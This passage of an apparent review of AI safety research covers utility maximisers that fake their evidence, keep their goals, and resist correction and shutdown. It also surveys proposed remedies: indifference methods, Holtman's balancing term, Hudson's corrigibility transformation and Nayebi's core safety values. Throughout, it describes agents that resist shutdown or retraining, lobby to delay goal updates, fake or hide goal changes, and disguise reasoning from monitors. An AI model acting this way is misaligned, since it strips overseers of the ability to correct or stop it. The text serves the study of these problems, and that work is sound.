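value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

The agent will certainly choose the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns an average of 0.8, that happens when the agent is more than about 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. Ring and Orseau make similar arguments about an agent that wants to observe a goal being reached, since the box can display the goal, and about one that wants to predict its observations correctly, since the box can display a very predictable picture. An agent that seeks new knowledge has less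 use for the box, because a picture it has programmed won't surprise it.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent should first learn a model of the world from its history, then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model. Write q for the learned model and z for a possible history of the model's internal states, including things the agent can't see. The utility of the agent's history h is then

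u(h) = Σz P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

This is an average over the possibilities for what is really happening, each weighted by its probability given everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's actions matter because a blue picture means something different when the agent knows it has just put a blue filter over its camera.

### A lamp and a coloured filter

Hibbard's examples of the remedy use true-or-false variables, but one is easier to picture as a lamp that shines red or blue. The lamp's colour is set at random every four steps and stays fixed in between. At each step, the agent guesses what colour the lamp will be at the next step. The agent can also make the lamp look red or blue by sliding a filter over its own camera.

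If utility is 1 whenever the guess matches the colour the agent sees, the agent should use the filter. It can then make every guess match and score 1 at every step. Hibbard's agent instead gets 1 when its guess matches the actual lamp, as represented in its model. By watching the lamp and keeping count, it can be certain of three colours in every four and has an even chance of guessing the other one. Its average utility is

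(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

With the filter permanently in place, it can only guess at random and averages 0.5. It therefore chooses to watch the lamp.

The agent only has to look once after each change, though, so using the filter for the other three steps neither helps nor hurts it. In Hibbard's other example, the hidden state has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern at every step, so looking away even once makes the agent slightly less accurate. In a fully predictable world, the agent could stop looking altogether once it had learned the pattern. Hibbard thinks this doesn't matter in practice because the real world is never perfectly predictable. He acknowledges that he has only shown the remedy working in examples and has not proved it for a broad class of agents.

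The learned model has to contain something that corresponds to the lamp, just as it must for the police robot's victims. The designers' description might match nothing in the model, or two things. The agent can also misunderstand what it sees. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair, even though it never meant to deceive itself.

In the example, the agent can't affect the lamp. If it could jam the lamp on red, it could guess red every time and score 1, instead of the 0.875 it gets by just watching. Its beliefs would be accurate and its utility function would refer to the actual lamp, but the designers might have wanted a working lamp. Basing utility on the world removes the agent's reason to fake the evidence, but doesn't stop it from changing the world in ways its designers didn't intend.

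### Learning human values in two stages

The same problem becomes much more serious when the utility function refers to people's happiness. Hibbard suggested in 2001 that AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people to make them look happier. His book proposes a design meant to prevent this. The design is also meant to solve the problem that an AI needs to be powerful to learn human values but isn't safe to use until it has learned them.

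In the first stage, a powerful system learns a model of the world, including its people, but takes no actions. Many simpler assistants each talk to only one person, and the powerful system observes these conversations along with the rest of people's lives. No single assistant learns enough about society to manipulate it. The powerful system looks for the model that best explains its past observations. Hibbard argues that it has no incentive to report a false model, because its reports cannot change those observations. Scientist AI's training objective is similarly meant to give it no incentive to choose answers for their effects.

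In the second stage, another system acts in the world and uses the model to evaluate possible futures. For each future, it asks the simulated version of every person to rate their own life there from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings. Suppose it could either improve a city's parks or secretly give everyone a drug that makes them delighted with anything. If it asked the people who would exist after each plan, they might rate their lives 0.7 with better parks and 1.0 on the drug, so it would choose the drug.

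Hibbard avoids this by having the system simulate people as they were before it acted and ask them to rate each future. These simulated residents might rate the parks 0.7 and the drugged city 0.1. Changing people's future opinions no longer raises the score, so the system improves the parks. It also counts only people who are already alive, because otherwise it could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please.

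### What the two-stage design leaves unsolved

Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding one person's ratings to another's. He limits everyone to the same scale, on the principle of one person, one vote. An average can still neglect a minority. If three people would rate their lives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under one plan, and all 0.6 under another, the first plan wins with an average of 0.63. Hibbard would apply a curve that gives more weight to improvements for people with low ratings. If the curve is a square root, the equal plan wins by 0.77 to 0.74. Somebody has to choose the curve, and that choice determines how much the majority may gain at the minority's expense.

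If the average excluded dead people, the system could raise the unequal plan's score from 0.63 to 0.9 by letting the unhappy person die. Hibbard therefore keeps people in the average after death, with a rating of 0. The death then lowers the score to 0.6, but a loss of about 0.03 is a weak deterrent. The curve would increase that loss to about 0.11. Beyond this penalty, the unhappy person's safety depends on how strongly the other two object to the death.

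People's values also change, and Hibbard thinks it would be catastrophic for AI to run the world for ever according to the values of the people alive when it started. He proposes that the system regularly update its model of people. But a system that maximises its present utility function may have a reason to prevent these updates, just as it may resist people who try to correct it or switch it off. The design also requires extremely intrusive surveillance, and its calculations are too large to carry out exactly.

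The simulated people may be least reliable when rating unfamiliar futures, which is where the system most depends on them. It can check their ratings of ordinary days against what real people say, but a powerful AI will consider futures unlike anything people have experienced. Hibbard acknowledges that touring such a future in a simulation isn't the same as living in it. A search through millions of futures may also favour those that real people would like less than the simulation predicts, for the same reason that the chess robot found the gaps between its penalties.

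Hibbard's procedure doesn't require anyone to understand the learned model. The system's designers could explain how it calculates a future's rating, but couldn't list the futures it would rate highest, which are the ones it will try to bring about. Hibbard doubts anyone could prove that such a system would keep to its designers' intentions in the real world. He proposes that the designers estimate the probability of failure and try to reduce it.

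## Can a utility maximiser be corrected and switched off?

Any maximiser may resist changes to its goal, as Hibbard's might resist updates to its model of people. Suppose a factory's controller values petrol cars, and the owners decide to make electric ones instead. The controller can foresee that it will build fewer petrol cars if its goal is changed, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It may understand that the owners no longer want petrol cars, but its utility function gives that fact no weight. Like the chess robot, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

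A maximiser's tendency to keep its utility function is useful if the function is good. A hospital, for example, would want a triage system that nobody could persuade to favour patients who offer bribes. But a maximiser would keep a bad function just as firmly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three reasons why developers may need to change a goal: they specified it wrongly, the system learned it wrongly, or they now want something else. More careful design could make the first two less common, but it wouldn't stop people from changing their minds.

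### Proofs that agents keep their goals

Hibbard proves by contradiction that his idealised agent keeps its decision rule. At each step, the agent chooses an action together with the rule it will use next, and it scores every pair by its present utility function. If the agent gained by switching to a new rule, that rule would at some later point have to choose a pair that scored higher than the old rule's choice. But the old rule always chooses the pair with the highest score, so the switch can't bring a gain.

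Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that the result depends on how an agent evaluates its future. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three versions of it:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It issues the command, and may then care only about stopping anyone from reversing it.
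- An *ignorant* agent uses its present function, but assumes that it will go on playing as it does now whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to the command and may ruin itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present function and foresees that its altered self would play badly. It leaves the command alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will keep choosing optimally by its original utility function, however it modifies itself. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it covers only changes the agent makes to itself. But they acknowledge that such an agent will also resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant it to learn that function gradually, it may switch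 off its own learning.

### When an agent would change its own goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that a maximiser will sometimes change its utility function because other people can see the function and may respond to it directly. Otherwise the change would seem paradoxical, since the agent could just change its behaviour.

For example, suppose the programmers of a paperclip-making AI become frightened and consider turning it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once they were no longer a threat to it. If they can read its utility function, the AI may do better to change that function so that it gives their wishes real weight. If it expects to make only 1,000 paperclips before they turn it off, but a million if it makes this change, then the change is an improvement even by its original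 function.

An agent might also change its goal to bargain better. If two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing unless they agree, one that visibly gives itself an enormous penalty for accepting less than $80 will probably get $80. If both do this, they get nothing.

According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its current function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe the function. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treat it, so its programmers have this kind of influence only while they can still turn it off. The AI would also do better by its original function if it could fake the change, or hide a program that later reversed it. Even an honest AI would choose the smallest concession that kept it running, which may not be the correction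 its programmers wanted.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a utility function that would remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown, and set out five requirements for it. The function should make the agent shut down when someone presses its shutdown button. It should give the agent no reason to prevent or cause a press. It should lead the agent to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

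A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 100 from its normal work. If shutting down when someone presses the off button is worth 60, the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If it is worth 150, the agent has a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects changed. If it won a lottery and then expected 500 from its normal work, it would again have a reason to prevent the press.

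Some philosophers would accept an agent that wants to shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that if such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming people, and that the shutdown would warn its developers of its dangerous abilities. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests from his version of the problem, because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues worry about an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button and threatens a catastrophe to make people press it.

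They therefore examine a version of the indifference method, which Stuart Armstrong devised. Let N be the agent's normal utility function, and let S score how well it shuts down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets N. If somebody does, it gets S plus a correction f:

f = E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

The agent calculates f separately for each action it could take before the press. If it expects 100 from normal work and a proper shutdown scores 1, then f is 99. If it later expects 500 from normal work, f rises to 499. The agent expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. After a press, nothing it does can change f, so it maximises S by shutting down.

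Before a press, however, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, so it takes no care to make the things it builds safe to shut down. Suppose it is writing the software for construction machines, and adding a stop command would reduce its normal utility by 1 unit. Leaving the command out would make a shutdown much more dangerous and lower S by 1,000. But f would rise by 1,001, so the agent leaves the command out because it would be 1 unit better off with or without a press.

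The agent can also exploit the correction by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then if the button hasn't been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10. The correction now gives the agent the equivalent of 10 on tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might plan to do something destructive after any bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

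Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expected utilities differently might stop the agent from exploiting bad luck. They considered the agent's neglect of stop commands harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it. They also pointed out that shutdown is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a large construction project. Stopping its cranes at once may endanger people nearby, but making the site safe first may require parts of the agent to keep working for days.

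### A replaceable goal

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the indifference method from a single shutdown to repeated changes of goal. Holtman's agent has a permanent *container reward*, which scores events using a second function, the *payload reward*. Authorised people can replace the payload through an input terminal, and one possible payload makes the agent switch itself off. Like any maximiser, the agent has a reason to protect its utility function, which here is the container, but the container always uses the latest payload.

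This alone would give the agent a reason to interfere with the uploads. It might, for example, persuade people to install a payload that gave it an enormous reward for doing nothing. Holtman therefore adds a *balancing term* at the moment when people replace an old payload p with a new one i:

balancing term = V(p) − V(i)

V(p) is the total future reward the agent could expect, from that moment, by maximising the old payload for ever, and V(i) is the corresponding total for the new payload. The balancing term adds the difference if the new payload offers less reward and subtracts it if the new payload offers more.

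Holtman tests the design on a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. People gradually turn against petrol cars, and after the agent's sixth step they upload a payload that scores each new petrol car at −2. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which delays the upload by L steps.

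Each act of lobbying costs the agent 2, the value of the tenth car. Each step of delay lets it earn 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones, so it gains 10L. Lobbying therefore pays once L is above 0.2, if we ignore discounting. For a factory that runs for 16 steps, with L equal to 1, the agent's total reward is:

| | No lobbying | Lobbying once |
|---|---|---|
| Without the balancing term | 220 | 228 |
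| With the balancing term | 320 | 318 |

If the agent doesn't lobby, it earns 120 from six steps of petrol cars and 100 from ten steps of electric cars. The old payload would have been worth 200 over those last ten steps, so the balancing term adds 100. If the agent lobbies once, it gets an extra step of petrol cars, but the balancing term covers only nine steps and adds 90. The smaller balancing term cancels the benefit of the delay and leaves the agent worse off by one car.

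Holtman's simulations, which ran for 25 steps and included discounting, gave consistent results. At L = 0.2, the agent without the balancing term lobbied once and gained an extra step of petrol production. In Holtman (2020), *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, a similar agent did the same even at L = 0.1. The simple break-even figure is therefore only approximate, apparently because the simulated factory works in whole steps, so a small delay can bring a full extra step of petrol production. At L = 1, the agent lobbied so persistently that it never had to build an electric car. At L = 5, it needed to lobby only about once every five steps to delay the change indefinitely. The agent with the balancing term never lobbied at any level he tested, and the upload always came after the sixth step.

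The balancing term also removes the agent's reason to build an arm that presses a button after bad luck. The agent calculates the term from its situation when its goal changes. If a coin has already landed tails, the agent can expect nothing more from its old goal, so pressing the button won't compensate it for missing heads.

### What Holtman's proofs leave open

Holtman proves that, until the payload changes, the agent does exactly what it would do if it maximised the current payload and expected to keep it for ever. Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal.

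Both proofs assume that the terminal correctly passes on the current and previous payloads. The proof of indifference also assumes that the copies of the payloads inside the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. If another machine could read those copies directly and respond to them, the guarantee might fail.

An agent that plans as if its goal will never change can waste a lot of effort. In another version of the factory, the agent can give up a step of production to install equipment that raises later output from 10 petrol cars to 16. The agent with the balancing term does this even in the step just before the upload, and then never uses the equipment. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar-panel subsidies until the day the policy ends, although its staff know that the subsidies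 don't work. The blindness keeps the agency under political control, but it can be wasteful. The agent may also neglect machinery that it will need only for its next goal. Holtman suggests adding a penalty for such neglect to the payload, which requires the designers to foresee the neglect.

Even with the balancing term, the agent lobbied in a second simulated world when L was between 0.4 and 0.8. In this world, people sabotage the petrol machinery if the factory is still making petrol cars three steps after the upload. The agent plans as if the upload won't change its goal, so it acts as though this attack is coming. It lobbies to delay the upload because that would also delay the imagined attack.

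At L = 1 and above, the agent stopped lobbying. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safeguard works better for more powerful agents. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since a powerful agent leaves the upload alone partly because its plan includes manipulating people later. In the imagined future, it can wait until after the upload and then lobby against the attack itself.

Holtman also lists dangers that the balancing term doesn't remove. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signals, but the terminal is also a physical object that the agent may dismantle for spare parts. The agent may build other agents that have no terminal. It may also fail to protect the terminal if someone attacks, bribes or blackmails it.

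In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman argues that an extended version of his design meets all five requirements, including the one about building other agents. He thinks Soares and colleagues found that their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour partly because their model put its utility function outside the world, where nothing could damage it. An agent whose reward function is part of the world has a reason to protect that function, including any correction it contains. But the second factory example shows that an agent can meet the formal requirements and still manipulate people.

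The agent might also accept a bribe to remove its correction. In one simulation, a visitor offers free petrol cars if the agent will delete the part of its reward function that stops it lobbying. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts to lobby. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it takes about 5,000 cars to bribe the agent.

A large penalty may lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to defences against unlikely threats, such as a meteorite hitting its computer. The penalty also makes the agent easier to blackmail. If someone threatens to alter its reward function unless it hands over two petrol cars, which are worth 4, it should comply as long as it thinks the threat has more than a 0.04% chance of being real.

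### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's method starts by giving the agent an easy way to refuse changes to its goal. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to spend effort on disabling buttons or deceiving people. The method then rewards the agent for each action as if it had refused, even when it accepts, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward for an action while accepting = value of the same action while refusing + δ

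The value on the right is the long-term value under the original goal. But the agent maximises only its immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future goal.

In Hudson's example, a robot wants to reach a target but has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. It can go straight there, or first make a detour to press a button that disables such requests. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, the detour reduces this to 8, and a request comes half the time:

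| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight and refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight and accepts requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disables requests and would refuse them | 8 | 8 |
| Disables requests but would accept them | 8 | 8 + δ |

The transformed robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. If its designers had instead rewarded it for shutting down, it might have walked back and forth over the tile until a request came.

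Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't place value on the agent having a particular goal. The transformed agent has no incentive to avoid changes that come through the approved channels, and until someone requests a change, it achieves the original goal as well as the original agent would. The performance result assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal is. That assumption would fail in the cases that Miller and colleagues describe, where people can read an agent's goal and treat the agent differently because of it.

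The agent must also lose some utility by interfering with the approved channels. If the robot's direct route passed over the button that disables requests, the robot would have no reason to avoid pressing it. The transformed agent also values each action as if it would refuse every change, so it probably shares the bureaucratic blindness of Holtman's agent and would install petrol equipment just before the switch to electric cars.

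The agent needs good predictions of what would happen if it refused, but an agent that works as intended hardly ever refuses, so it gets little direct evidence. Hudson found that the method worked in simple grid worlds. Putting a version of it in language models' prompts also greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to stop a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

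### Giving safety more weight than the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single ordinary reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent receives no reward after shutting down, it can rewire its reward to give itself more than twice the highest genuine reward, and the reward function mistakenly rewards some disasters.

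Nayebi proposes five scores instead. In order of importance, they reward the agent for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximises their weighted sum. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, while waiting for permission earns 100 and acting without it loses 100. Compared with waiting, acting without permission can then gain at most 20 on the task but always loses 200 on the permission score. This works because the task's value is limited. Unlike the layered utilities of Benavoli and colleagues, these weights are ordinary numbers, so the agent remains an expected-utility maximiser.

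Nayebi proves that in a game with one decision, the best policy is always to wait for permission, keep the off switch working and tell the truth. The first part follows almost automatically, because the agent is rewarded for waiting. That reward also makes the agent ask about everything, so it would be tiresome to use for a job with many small decisions, such as trimming a thousand twigs.

If the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the largest error over all possible histories. A truthfulness score that is accurate on average could still be badly wrong in a situation its training didn't cover, and a strong optimiser might seek out that situation.

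A further theorem covers a sequence of decisions, including decisions to create other agents that inherit the same scores, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each of three safety margins has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's largest possible value. One of the margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives a benefit two steps away less than an eightieth of the weight it gives the same benefit now, so it could hardly plan at all. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but this can't help, because it also increases M.

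Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the safety requirements. Such a program could also determine whether any computer program will ever stop, which Turing proved impossible. But checking an agent for a fixed number of steps is feasible, so developers can get firmer guarantees about a system that runs for a limited time.

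### Building up in stages

Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, proposes starting with limited systems of this kind. He compares them to the wooden frames that ancient builders used to hold up stone arches, which would fall down if left half-built. The builders removed the frame once the arch could support itself. Developers would use the restricted systems to model human values and forms of government, and to construct safety proofs for successors with fewer restrictions.

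A restricted system could also have a fixed fallback that doesn't depend on its utility function. For example, a missile controller could search for the best interception but hand control to an operator whenever its radar readings failed a check. This is easy to arrange if the search considers only when to fire interceptors. If the controller can also plan changes to its own equipment, it may find a way to stop the check from failing.

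The staged approach reduces the need to correct a powerful maximiser, because people can find mistakes while the systems are still weak. If a system stops after a fixed time that it can't extend, people can replace it without its cooperation. But a maximiser that helps to design its successor has a reason to pass on its own utility function, including any mistakes in it. Its developers would therefore need to use a simple program that they trust to check its proofs that the successor meets the written safety conditions. People would still have to decide whether those conditions match what they intended.
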